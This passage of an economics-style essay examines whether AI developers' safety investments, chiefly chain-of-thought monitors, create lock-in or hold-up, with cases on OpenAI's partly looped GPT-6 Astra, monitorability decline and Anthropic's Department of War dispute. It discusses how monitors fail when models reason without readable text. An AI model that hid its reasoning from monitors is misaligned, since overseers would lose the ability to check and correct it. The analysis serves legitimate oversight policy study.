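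The UK institute, an outside tester, has seen a similar trend in the models it tested before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

If scaling alone makes models less readable, monitors built for a specific design also become less effective as models grow. Like short-lived evaluations, they then give the developer less and less reason to keep that design. A developer loses little by giving up a monitor that already misses a lot, so it may find it easiest to abandon readable designs just when its models are most capable.

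Developers may be able to slow the wear. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

Here H stands for uncertainty. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the output perfectly, the last term is zero and the reward is at its maximum. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable after particular kinds of training, and monitorability improved in all three. A repair in post-training should be much cheaper than a new model. However, none of the three had become less monitorable through a change of architecture, so the results don't show that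 the method would restore monitorability after such a change.

### The dispute over Astra's design

Premise 3 came close to a real test in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer, in GPT-6 Astra. Such a network runs its computation through the same layers repeatedly, as in the example with 200 steps. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the method in only a portion of the network. The method can make a model considerably cheaper to run, which is valuable when many businesses are complaining about the price of frontier models. It also keeps part of the reasoning from ever appearing in words.

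Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of the method to keep the reasoning legible. If they are right, OpenAI gave up some of the possible gain from a new design so that its monitors would keep working. This is the closest thing on the public record to a developer limiting its choice of design to preserve an oversight tool.

This isn't very strong evidence of lock-in, though. OpenAI gave the account while it was under criticism, and it hasn't disclosed how much efficiency it gave up, if any. More importantly, a company that values oversight would want readable reasoning even if it had never built a monitor, so OpenAI's restraint could be a sound preference unrelated to protecting earlier work.

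Despite the restraint, monitorability fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 position paper and by then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to more intelligent models rather than to architecture. OpenAI's November study is compatible with this explanation but doesn't entirely rule out a role for architecture, because some architectural changes did improve unwritten reasoning.

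Several critics who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that if looping became normal, other companies might take it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. An informal norm like that can further discourage a developer from switching designs, but only as long as people think other companies are keeping to it.

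### What OpenAI has built and promised

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of a model if its reasoning became less readable during training. The researchers also asked developers that adopt a design without monitorable reasoning to explain the decision in the model's system card. OpenAI has measured monitorability and published the results. Pachocki said only that more details about the design would follow.

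OpenAI has also greatly expanded its monitoring. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research began testing its internal monitoring system in the summer of 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). It now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all customer use of Astra that involves tools, which OpenAI says comes "with significant compute cost". In an August interview quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, and that a larger training run was on hold until new safeguards were in place.

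This expansion gives OpenAI more to lose from a design that reasons without text. Its staff's procedures, its records of past alarms and some of its safety arguments now depend on a model with readable reasoning. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out two requirements for such an argument. Models must keep reasoning in monitorable text, or someone must train another model to translate their reasoning into it. Developers must also show that a model can't cause a catastrophe with the reasoning it does without text. A developer whose model didn't reason in text would depend on the translator, and nobody has published what a reliable one would cost.

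OpenAI's promises bind it less than its investments do. In the Astra system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but doesn't define the limit. It also calls readable reasoning a core goal of its research, which commits it only to trying. The EU's code of practice for AI developers creates a duty to report a decline, which is weaker than a duty to prevent one. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the code turns the reporting the position paper requested into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

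Developers seem to be preparing for oversight that depends less on readable text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) observes that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. When OpenAI released Astra, it wrote that the results showed the importance of other ways to audit alignment. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed fixed evaluations and adversarial audits alongside monitoring. Each tool that works without readable text reduces what a developer would lose by switching designs. This is mostly good for safety, but it also removes a reason to keep the text readable.

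### Why a monitor binds less than a machine

The main objection to premise 3 is that a developer can release a model without its monitor, whereas a factory can't produce without its machine. Suppose a developer would gain 60 from a new design. Rebuilding the monitors for it would cost 80, and releasing it without them would cause outsiders 70 in expected harm. The table compares the choices, taking the present design with its working monitors as zero.

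| Choice | Developer | Outsiders | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the old design | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch and rebuild the monitors | 60 − 80 = −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Switch without monitors | 60 | −70 | −10 |

A developer that insists on monitoring keeps its current model design because switching would leave it 20 worse off, while one that doesn't insist on monitoring switches and gains 60. Both own the same monitors and face the same price for new ones. The old monitors keep a developer from switching only if someone requires oversight or the developer values it for its own sake. Premise 3 therefore needs a qualification. Changing course may well destroy value, but that value may belong to people who have no say in the decision.

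The developer may bear some of the harm itself, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. Write G for the gain from the new design, R for the cost of rebuilding the monitors, H for the harm to outsiders and λ for the share of that harm that comes back to the developer as a cost. The developer stays with the old design only if both ways of switching lose money:

R > G and λH > G

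With the numbers above, λ must exceed 60/70, or about 86%. Few companies bear that much of the harm they cause, and the harm from a catastrophe could exceed the value of everything a company owns. A regulator could make up the difference with a penalty. If the developer bore half of the harm, or 35, an expected penalty of more than 25 for releasing the model unmonitored would lead it to keep the old design. If the regulator caught only half of such releases, the actual penalty would have to be more than 50.

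Developers also have selfish reasons to read their models' reasoning. Korbak and colleagues mention that it helps staff notice when an evaluation has gone wrong, such as through a bug in the test software, which even a company that cares only about sales wants to know. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together July's attack on Hugging Face. After an incident like that, a developer that couldn't explain what its models had done would have trouble reassuring anyone. These benefits reduce G. If they were worth 15, the silent design would gain the developer only 45, still enough to make it switch.

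A developer that stays with its old design is locked in only if it would choose the new one when starting over. Starting over with the new design, it would pay 80 for monitors and gain 60, a net loss of 20. With the old design, it would pay whatever the old monitors cost to build, so it would choose the new design if they cost more than 20. A developer whose old monitors cost 50 is therefore locked in by them, while one whose monitors cost 5 would choose the old design anyway.

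It is hard to judge where real developers fall. A basic monitor that reads a model's reasoning costs little to build, since early versions were ordinary language models with suitable instructions. The readability of the reasoning would be expensive to replace, but developers got it free with a design they had adopted for other reasons. This suggests that much of what looks like lock-in through safety investment is an advantage of the old design itself. OpenAI's newer and much larger monitoring system may have moved the company some way towards lock-in through safety investment.

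### When lock-in protects the public

With the numbers in the table, outsiders should prefer that the developer stay locked in, since every way of switching produces an overall loss. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that gains in capability must not reduce scrutability, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A legal requirement to monitor would serve that aim here by making the developer count a loss it could otherwise ignore.

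But if going without the monitors harmed outsiders by only 40, switching would bring a total gain of 20, and a developer that insisted on monitoring would forgo that gain. The harm might be that low because the model is too weak to do much damage, or because the old monitors had degraded and no longer prevented much.

A cheaper kind of oversight can also change the result. Suppose the developer could monitor the new model's actions instead of its reasoning, at a cost of 30, and that this would cut the harm to outsiders from 70 to 20. The developer would then gain 30 from switching and outsiders would lose 20, for a net gain of 10. A rule requiring monitors that read reasoning would block this option, while a rule capping the remaining harm at 20 would allow it and still forbid switching without monitors. Adding up the gains and losses doesn't settle whether outsiders should accept a loss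 of 20 so that a company can gain 30.

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that firm commitments to protect chains of thought in their present form could get in the way of better safety measures. Their example is process supervision, which trains the reasoning itself instead of rewarding only the result. It might make models substantially better aligned and slightly harder to monitor, and they thought a developer could reasonably accept that tradeoff. But a developer that only wants a cheaper model can make the same argument. Outsiders could judge the argument better if developers published measurements of the gain in alignment and the loss of monitorability together, but so far developers have mostly published the two separately.

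### Reactor licensing as a precedent

In nuclear power, an early choice of design shaped the safety rules for decades. Most power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the core. The US Navy adopted light-water reactors early for its submarines and spent heavily on developing them. When a civilian market appeared, light water had a long head start, and it was well established before other designs were ready. Some economists think light water was the inferior technology, which would make it an example of Arthur's lock-in.

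Buyers also committed before they had good cost information. The manufacturers sold the first commercial plants at fixed prices and took significant losses on 14 of them, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017). The low prices led many electricity companies to underestimate what later plants would cost. By the time the actual costs of building and running the earliest plants were known, the companies had ordered most of the plants that exist today.

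The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed today's large plants under two sets of regulations, Part 50 and Part 52, which are largely tailored to light-water reactors. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that many newer designs don't fit these regulations neatly. A company with a different kind of reactor therefore had to deal with requirements written for light-water reactors, which is a switching cost that comes from oversight. This cost probably reinforced the lead of light water more than it created it, since the Navy chose light water before the rules were written.

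In 2019, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor technology. Those rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, and the NRC calls them the first new framework for licensing reactors in decades. They rely on analysis of risk and performance instead of assuming one design. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* notes that Part 53 is optional, so companies can still use the older rules. A similar change for AI would replace a rule that requires monitoring a model's written reasoning with one that limits the harm remaining after safeguards.

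The comparison with reactors has limits. No one may run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence, so reactor companies are in the position of the developer that must have monitoring, while AI developers mostly are not. AI models also change faster than reactors. Congress and the commission took seven years to replace the rules, and a reactor hardly changes in that time, but OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months. An AI rule tied to one design could therefore be out of date before anyone finished drafting its replacement.

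Nuclear reactors and AI models differ most in the evidence regulators can rely on. Engineers can measure temperature, pressure and radiation in a reactor that uses gas or molten salt, so regulators can still check compliance with a design-neutral rule. If a model reasons silently, the monitor has no written reasoning to read, and no rule can restore it. Regulators could instead set a standard for results, such as the share of serious misbehaviour that a developer's oversight must catch, and leave the method open. They would first have to decide what share is enough, which Korbak and colleagues list among the questions researchers have yet to answer.

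## Hold-up by a customer or partner

Switching costs can keep a developer on an old design even if nobody tries to exploit them. Williamson worried more about hold-up, in which one party uses its partner's dependence on a specific investment to extract better terms after the partner has made that investment.

Suppose a government agrees to pay a developer 60 for access to its model with a purpose-built review system. The system costs 40 to build and 10 to run, so the developer expects to earn 10. Once the system is built, offering it to other customers instead would bring in only 15 after running costs. If the government then asks to pay less, the developer is better off agreeing than leaving as long as the price stays above 25, because 25 minus the running cost of 10 equals the 15 it could earn elsewhere. The government can therefore cut the price by up to 35, the whole quasi-rent, and leave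 the developer with a loss of 25.

The government could demand weaker safeguards or an earlier release instead of money. A developer that considers only its finances would accept any change that costs it less than 35.

Even if no hold-up occurs, the risk of it can also deter the developer from building the system. If the developer sees a probability h that the government will push the payment down to 25, it expects to earn 10 − 35h. It therefore refuses the job if h is above about 29%, even if the government values the system at far more than 60.

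### Williamson's three contracts

Williamson compares three ways of dealing with this hazard. In the first, the assets are general-purpose and neither side needs protection. A developer that sells the government its ordinary commercial service has built nothing specifically for that customer, so it can refuse a bad offer, and competition sets the price.

A supplier that makes a specific investment without a safeguard will want a higher price. If the developer puts the chance of hold-up at 40%, it must charge about 83 to expect the same profit of 10. The government then pays 83 with probability 0.6 and 25 with probability 0.4, which averages 60. The government gains nothing on average from being free to break the deal, because the higher price already accounts for that risk. Both sides also spend time and money on disputes.

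With a safeguard, the price can return to 60. For example, the government could promise a cancellation payment of 35. The developer would then get 50 if the government left (15 from other customers plus the 35), the same amount it would earn after running costs if the government stayed. If the payment were 50, the developer would earn more by driving the government away than by serving it.

### When each firm buys from the other

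Trade in both directions can also serve as a safeguard. In Williamson's example, a product has a price of 2 and costs the seller 1 to make, which the seller avoids if it doesn't make the product. Anything the seller spent earlier on equipment is sunk. The buyer learns what the product is worth to it only after the seller has invested. It may be worth 4, slightly under 2 (say 1.9) or 0.

The two firms together gain from trade whenever the product is worth more than 1. A firm that only buys compares the product's value with the price of 2, so it refuses a product worth 1.9 and gives up a joint gain of 0.9 to avoid a loss of 0.1 to itself. If each firm buys from the other at the same price, and refusing to buy means losing its own sale, then trading also earns each firm a margin of 1 on what it sells.

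| Value to the buyer | Joint gain per unit | A firm that only buys | A firm that buys and sells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | Gains 2, accepts | Gains 3, accepts |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | Loses 0.1, refuses | Gains 0.9, accepts |
| 0 | −1 | Loses 2, refuses | Loses 1, refuses |

When both firms face similar conditions at the same time, a firm that both buys and sells always makes the efficient choice, because its own gain equals the joint gain per unit. If the product is worth 0 to one firm and 4 to the other, the first refuses because it would lose 1 overall, and the second misses a purchase it badly wanted.

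### Coal contracts and car bodies

Joskow's study of 277 coal contracts is the best-known field evidence on dedicated assets. Joskow used a contract's annual quantity as a proxy for them, since a mine has more to lose when a larger customer leaves. The study also compared regions that differ in how well coal and boilers suit each other, and separated out power plants built beside the mine. On all three measures, contracts ran longer when the mine and the plant depended more on each other. Contracts with plants beside the mine ran longer by roughly a decade.

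These results support Williamson, but quantity is an imperfect measure of dedicated assets. A large contract may also run longer because it costs more to negotiate, or because a large plant needs coal for decades. A long contract is evidence that firms feared hold-up, but not that anyone tried it.

General Motors and Fisher Body are the usual example of hold-up. In 1919 the two signed a ten-year contract under which General Motors would buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher, at cost plus a percentage. The contract protected Fisher's investment in new capacity. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that it also let Fisher exploit General Motors when demand for closed bodies grew much faster than expected. On their account, Fisher used expensive production methods and refused to build plants next to General Motors' own, until General Motors bought the rest of the company in 1926.

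Ronald Coase, in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), disputed much of this. General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, and Coase found that Fisher did build plants near those of General Motors. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber reached a similar conclusion in *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000) and attributed the merger to the need for closer coordination. Klein continued to defend the hold-up account. Economists still disagree after decades of work with company records and court testimony, so it is probably premature to diagnose hold-up confidently in a months-old dispute between an AI developer and its customer.

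### Anthropic and the Department of War

Premise 5 requires a counterparty in a position like the coal buyer's or the carmaker's. A large government customer is the most obvious candidate. The best-documented case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

Anthropic and the Department of War had both invested before their dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department itself began using Claude that year "in connection with various military operations", according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Contractors had also built Claude into products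 they sold to the government.

Anthropic had developed Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and had gone through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

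In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another of the department's platforms. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written with the surveillance that AI makes possible in mind. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

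On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut the company off from the department, anyone affiliated with the department and other agencies. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

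Anthropic's main threat would have been to stop supplying Claude, but Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department also had others to turn to, since contract records that the Intercept obtained by suing show it working closely with OpenAI, Google and xAI (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That period ended on 2 September, but on 11 September the department was still preparing to move the last of its classified work by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A switch that takes about seven months under direct orders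 suggests that the department was moderately dependent on Claude.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, a judge in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that its stated security reasons had little support. Anthropic had no access to its models once they were running in the department's systems, and the government no longer disputed this. She also noted that the department was free to choose any AI supplier.

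The appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two findings about the technology may be compatible, since a company that can't alter an installed model can still change the next version.

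On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

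The trade outlet MeriTalk reported in April that contractors could still use Claude for other work, but lawyers now suggest that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

### Was it hold-up?

The timing is consistent with hold-up. The department knew about the two prohibitions when it signed the 2025 agreement, let Anthropic build up a business with national security users, and then demanded that the company remove the prohibitions. It had not previously treated them as a security risk.

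Other facts fit hold-up poorly. The demand first came up over a new deployment, and a customer may reasonably want different terms for new business. The department then applied the same clause to all its AI suppliers, including those that had invested little. It wasn't asking for a lower price. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the department would do with Claude than about who would decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

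The size of the threat is the strongest reason to doubt that this was ordinary hold-up. In the review system example, the government could take no more than 35, because the developer could always leave. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.25% of what the company spent on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a simple threat to take the work elsewhere would have been weak. The supply chain label put far more at risk. Anthropic presented evidence to the appeals court of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, mostly from business unrelated to assets built for the department.

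The label also affected how easily Anthropic could redeploy its assets. Claude Gov and the company's security clearance were useful to many agencies, so losing one agency as a customer should not have stranded much of the investment. But the president's order removed all the federal buyers at once. A customer that can forbid others to buy can make general-purpose capacity as hard to reuse as a dedicated asset, and the supplier may not foresee this when it invests.

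The dispute therefore looks like a real disagreement over terms, which the department tried to win with powers no private customer has. Katsas's reasoning amounts to a fear of hold-up in the other direction, in which a buyer depends on a supplier and worries about what the supplier will do later. But Anthropic had asked for no new concessions, and its offers to help the department leave would have reduced the dependence that a hold-up exploits.

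Anthropic's refusal to give in bears on premise 5. The two prohibitions were contract clauses, so dropping them would have wasted no safety investment, while keeping them endangered everything the company had built for the government. Its dedicated assets therefore gave Anthropic a reason to weaken its safeguards. Either those assets were too small to change the decision, or the company cared more about its principles or its reputation with staff and other customers.

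### Firms that build on a developer's model

Most customers can't threaten a developer in this way. A travel agency that runs a chatbot on someone else's model has little power alone, but it does negotiate over what it pays, and the developer has usually done its safety work by then. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this situation with one provider and several competing firms. They move in a fixed order:

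1. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety work to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Accidents such as bad advice or toxic answers cost the firms money, and in the main version of the model they cost the provider nothing directly. The provider cares about safety only because a safer model is worth a higher fee. A firm's cost per unit of output is

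a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety investment, k is the firm's own, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's work transfers to the firm's task. The other letters are constants. An investment here means examples for safety training.

The provider pays the whole cost of n but has to share the gain when it bargains. If the firms also invest and pay by subscription, the provider chooses

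n = (mφρλ / λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

Here m is the number of firms, φ is the provider's share in the bargain, and λ and λₚ are the costs of an extra example to a firm and to the provider. Removing φ from the formula gives the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, given how the firms respond. With eight firms, equal costs, ρ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, the provider chooses a level of 4, whereas 16 would maximise total profit.

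This is a mild form of the hold-up problem. The firms bargain over a gain that the provider has already paid for, without anyone breaking a promise. The problem arises even though the provider's work is useful to all eight firms, because the provider has to bargain with each of them separately.

The shortfall doesn't necessarily make the final product less safe. In Tsoy's model, each firm tops up its safety to a fixed target. If there are eight firms, the target is 10, and the provider chooses 4, which is worth 2 to each firm after the loss in transfer, each firm adds 8. If the provider chooses 16, which is worth 4 to each firm, each adds 6. Safety is 10 either way. The provider starts at 1 for free, so the total cost is 3 + 64 = 67 in the first case and 15 + 48 = 63 in the second. The industry spends 4 more in the first case because the firms repeat work that the provider could have done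 once. Underinvestment can lower the final level of safety only where the provider does so much that the firms add nothing.

Tsoy also finds that if a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and safety stays the same. Adding new liability usually increases investment, unless it cuts profits too much. Competition between providers would lower the fees but not change the investment, provided that switching providers is costly for firms. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it applies to harms such as a chatbot embarrassing a travel agency and is of little use in deciding whether a developer should release a dangerous model.

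### When a safety rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), reaches a more worrying result with a similar pair of players. In the simplest version of its model, a general-purpose producer raises safety from 0 to x, and a specialist then raises it from x to y. They agree beforehand how to split the revenue, which is proportional to y. Each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

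With an even split and all other constants set to 1, each player adds 0.25 and final safety is 0.5. Each earns 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the producer, to deliver safety of at least 0.49. This looks harmless, since the product already exceeds it. But the producer can now do nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist do the work:

- The producer adds nothing and earns half the revenue, 0.245.
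- The specialist adds 0.49 and earns 0.245 − 0.49² = 0.0049, barely enough to keep it in business.

In this example, safety falls only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49. But Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both parties a share, some weak rule on the specialist reduces safety.

Rules for both players can have the opposite effect. If the producer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each player earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Both players wanted to promise this much investment, but neither could trust the other to deliver it after the first had invested. The rules work like a safeguard in Williamson's third contract.

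### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never lowers investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. A very strict standard can drive the provider or the firms out of the market, but a weak one has no effect or helps. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier paper's results to that paper's simplified quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining.

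The second part of that explanation is slightly unfair, because Laufer and colleagues do include bargaining. They put it before the investments, while Tsoy puts it after the provider's investment. In Tsoy's model, a provider that cuts its safety work therefore gets a lower fee, because its product is worth less to the firms. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the producer has already agreed on its share of the revenue, and it leaves the specialist to pay for the missing work.

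Costs probably matter at least as much. Each extra example costs Tsoy's firms the same, so they add enough examples to reach their target whatever the provider does, and a standard below that target has no effect. The specialist in the other model adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives. If the producer does less, the final product becomes less safe, but only down to the legal minimum, which makes the minimum worth exploiting.

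Neither assumption fits every developer. Tsoy's order fits better when fees are negotiated after a model is finished, while Laufer and colleagues' is closer to a long partnership with an agreed revenue share. A customer that reaches a model only through the developer's servers can't retrain its weights or read its activations, so it can't add to safety work that requires such access. The public would bear the full effect of the developer's underinvestment in that work.

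### Evaluators who depend on access

An outside evaluator may be easier to hold up than the developer. By ending the evaluator's access, the developer can make the evaluator's knowledge of its systems nearly worthless. That risk gives the evaluator a reason to soften its findings, even if nobody has threatened it.

METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions and to state its main conclusions freely is one safeguard against this. METR depends on developers, but it still published unflattering findings about OpenAI's internal monitoring after weeks of privileged access. It is harder to know what evaluators leave out or which ones never get access. Amodei wants legislation that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. This would weaken the threat to end access, though a developer that could choose its evaluators would still have some leverage over them.

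The evaluator has less power over the developer. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that dislikes its evaluator's terms can find another evaluator or go without, though its reputation would suffer somewhat. But if a law required an outside assessment before release, an evaluator that already knew the developer's systems could ask for a higher fee or more access just before a launch, when the developer would have no time to replace it.

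### Cloud suppliers

Frontier developers rent much of their computing power from a few large companies. They tune their software to particular chips, and would lose some of that investment if they left a supplier that raised its prices. A common defence is to use several suppliers. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it was using chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, which takes extra engineering work but makes a threat from any one of them less serious.

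The supplier may be at greater risk of hold-up. A company that builds data centres because it expects one developer to fill them owns dedicated assets, like the coal mine with one large customer, unless other buyers would pay a similar price for the capacity. Suppliers therefore have good reason to insist on long contracts that require the developer to pay whether or not it uses the computers.

Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their own cloud platforms, which makes the relationship resemble Williamson's reciprocal trade. If either cut off Anthropic's computing power, it would risk losing a product that its own customers pay for. This probably protects Anthropic against hold-up better than a contract alone could.

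None of this is specific to safety investments. A higher price for computing power raises the cost of monitoring, but also of everything else the developer does. The effect on release decisions comes from the commitments, because a developer that shelves a model after a bad test still has to pay for the capacity it reserved, and its cloud partner loses sales. Both therefore have a financial reason to want the model on the market.

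## Sunk safety investments between rivals

A customer may be able to exploit a developer's sunk investment, but the same investment may threaten a rival. Williamson observed in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that credible commitments and credible threats both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. Commitments support exchange between partners, while threats are "unilateral efforts to preempt an advantage" over a competitor. He expected that commitments would generally make trade more efficient and that threats would commonly harm society.

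An AI developer deals with customers and rivals at the same time, so the same safety investment could weaken its position with a customer and strengthen it against a rival. The comparison in premise 5 of the lock-in argument, between the developer and a party in a buyer-seller relationship, covers only its dealings with customers and other partners.

### How a sunk cost can keep a rival out

The standard model of such a threat comes from *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1980). An incumbent serves a market that an entrant is considering joining. The incumbent first decides how much capacity to build. The entrant sees this and decides whether to enter. If it enters, each firm produces the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces.

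Suppose the price is P = 10 − Q, where Q is the firms' total output. Each unit costs 1 to produce and needs capacity that costs 3. Entering the market costs another 2.

If the incumbent has built nothing in advance, each unit costs either firm 4 to produce. Each firm's best output is then (6 − the other's output)/2, so both produce 2 and the price is 6. Each earns (6 − 4) × 2 = 4. The entrant nets 2 after paying to enter, so it enters.

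Suppose the incumbent has already paid for 4 units of capacity and cannot get the money back. Each unit up to that limit now costs it only 1 more to produce. Its best output becomes (9 − the entrant's output)/2, while the entrant's is still (6 − the incumbent's output)/2. Both conditions hold when the incumbent produces 4 and the entrant produces 1. The price is then 5, so the entrant would earn (5 − 4) × 1 = 1 before the cost of entry but lose 1 overall, and it stays out.

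An incumbent without the capacity could still threaten to produce 4 units, but the entrant would have no reason to believe it, because the incumbent would do best by producing 2 once both firms were in the market. Sinking the cost of the capacity makes the threat believable because it changes how much the incumbent would want to produce after entry.

The threat is also profitable. Without the entrant, the incumbent sells 4 units at a price of 6 and earns 8 after all its costs, compared with at most 4.5 alongside the entrant. A smaller capacity of about 3.2 units would still keep the entrant out and would earn the incumbent almost 9.

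The threat depends on the capacity being hard to redeploy. If the incumbent could sell unused capacity for 2 a unit, each unit it used would cost it 3, the running cost of 1 plus the forgone sale price of 2. After entry it would use only about 2.7 units and sell the rest, and the entrant would net about 0.8. Williamson concludes more generally that if no costs are specific, an established firm looks like a newcomer and can keep others out only by pricing at cost, which leaves it no profit to protect.

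Economists have disagreed about whether incumbents hold idle capacity. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms do so to deter entry. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit traced this result to a threat the incumbent would not want to carry out. In the example above, the incumbent uses everything it builds. Allen, Deneckere and colleagues found in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (2000) that idle capacity can still arise if firms compete on price after building.

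A more serious difficulty is that these models assume one incumbent, while AI already has several developers at the frontier. Williamson thought that anyone applying the models to a market with several established firms had a heavy burden of proof. At most, one developer's investment might discourage a newcomer or make an existing rival's next model less profitable.

### Whose alternatives matter

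In the earlier hold-up example, a government could force down the price of a purpose-built review system because the developer could not sell it elsewhere for nearly as much. Nicita and Vatiero (2014), in *Dixit versus Williamson*, point out that a demand for a lower price is believable only if the government can buy elsewhere. An investment that is hard to redeploy worsens the developer's alternatives, but it also worsens the government's if it discourages competing suppliers.

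Suppose the agreed price is 60 and another company would supply an equally good system for 40. The government can credibly demand 40, and the developer will agree, because any price above 25 is better for it than leaving. But if the developer's investment has kept other companies out, and the government would rather pay 60 than go without, its demand for 40 is a bluff. This reasoning assumes that an alternative gives a party leverage only if that party would take it. Under other bargaining rules, the government could still win part of the 35 between the agreed price and the developer's minimum of 25.

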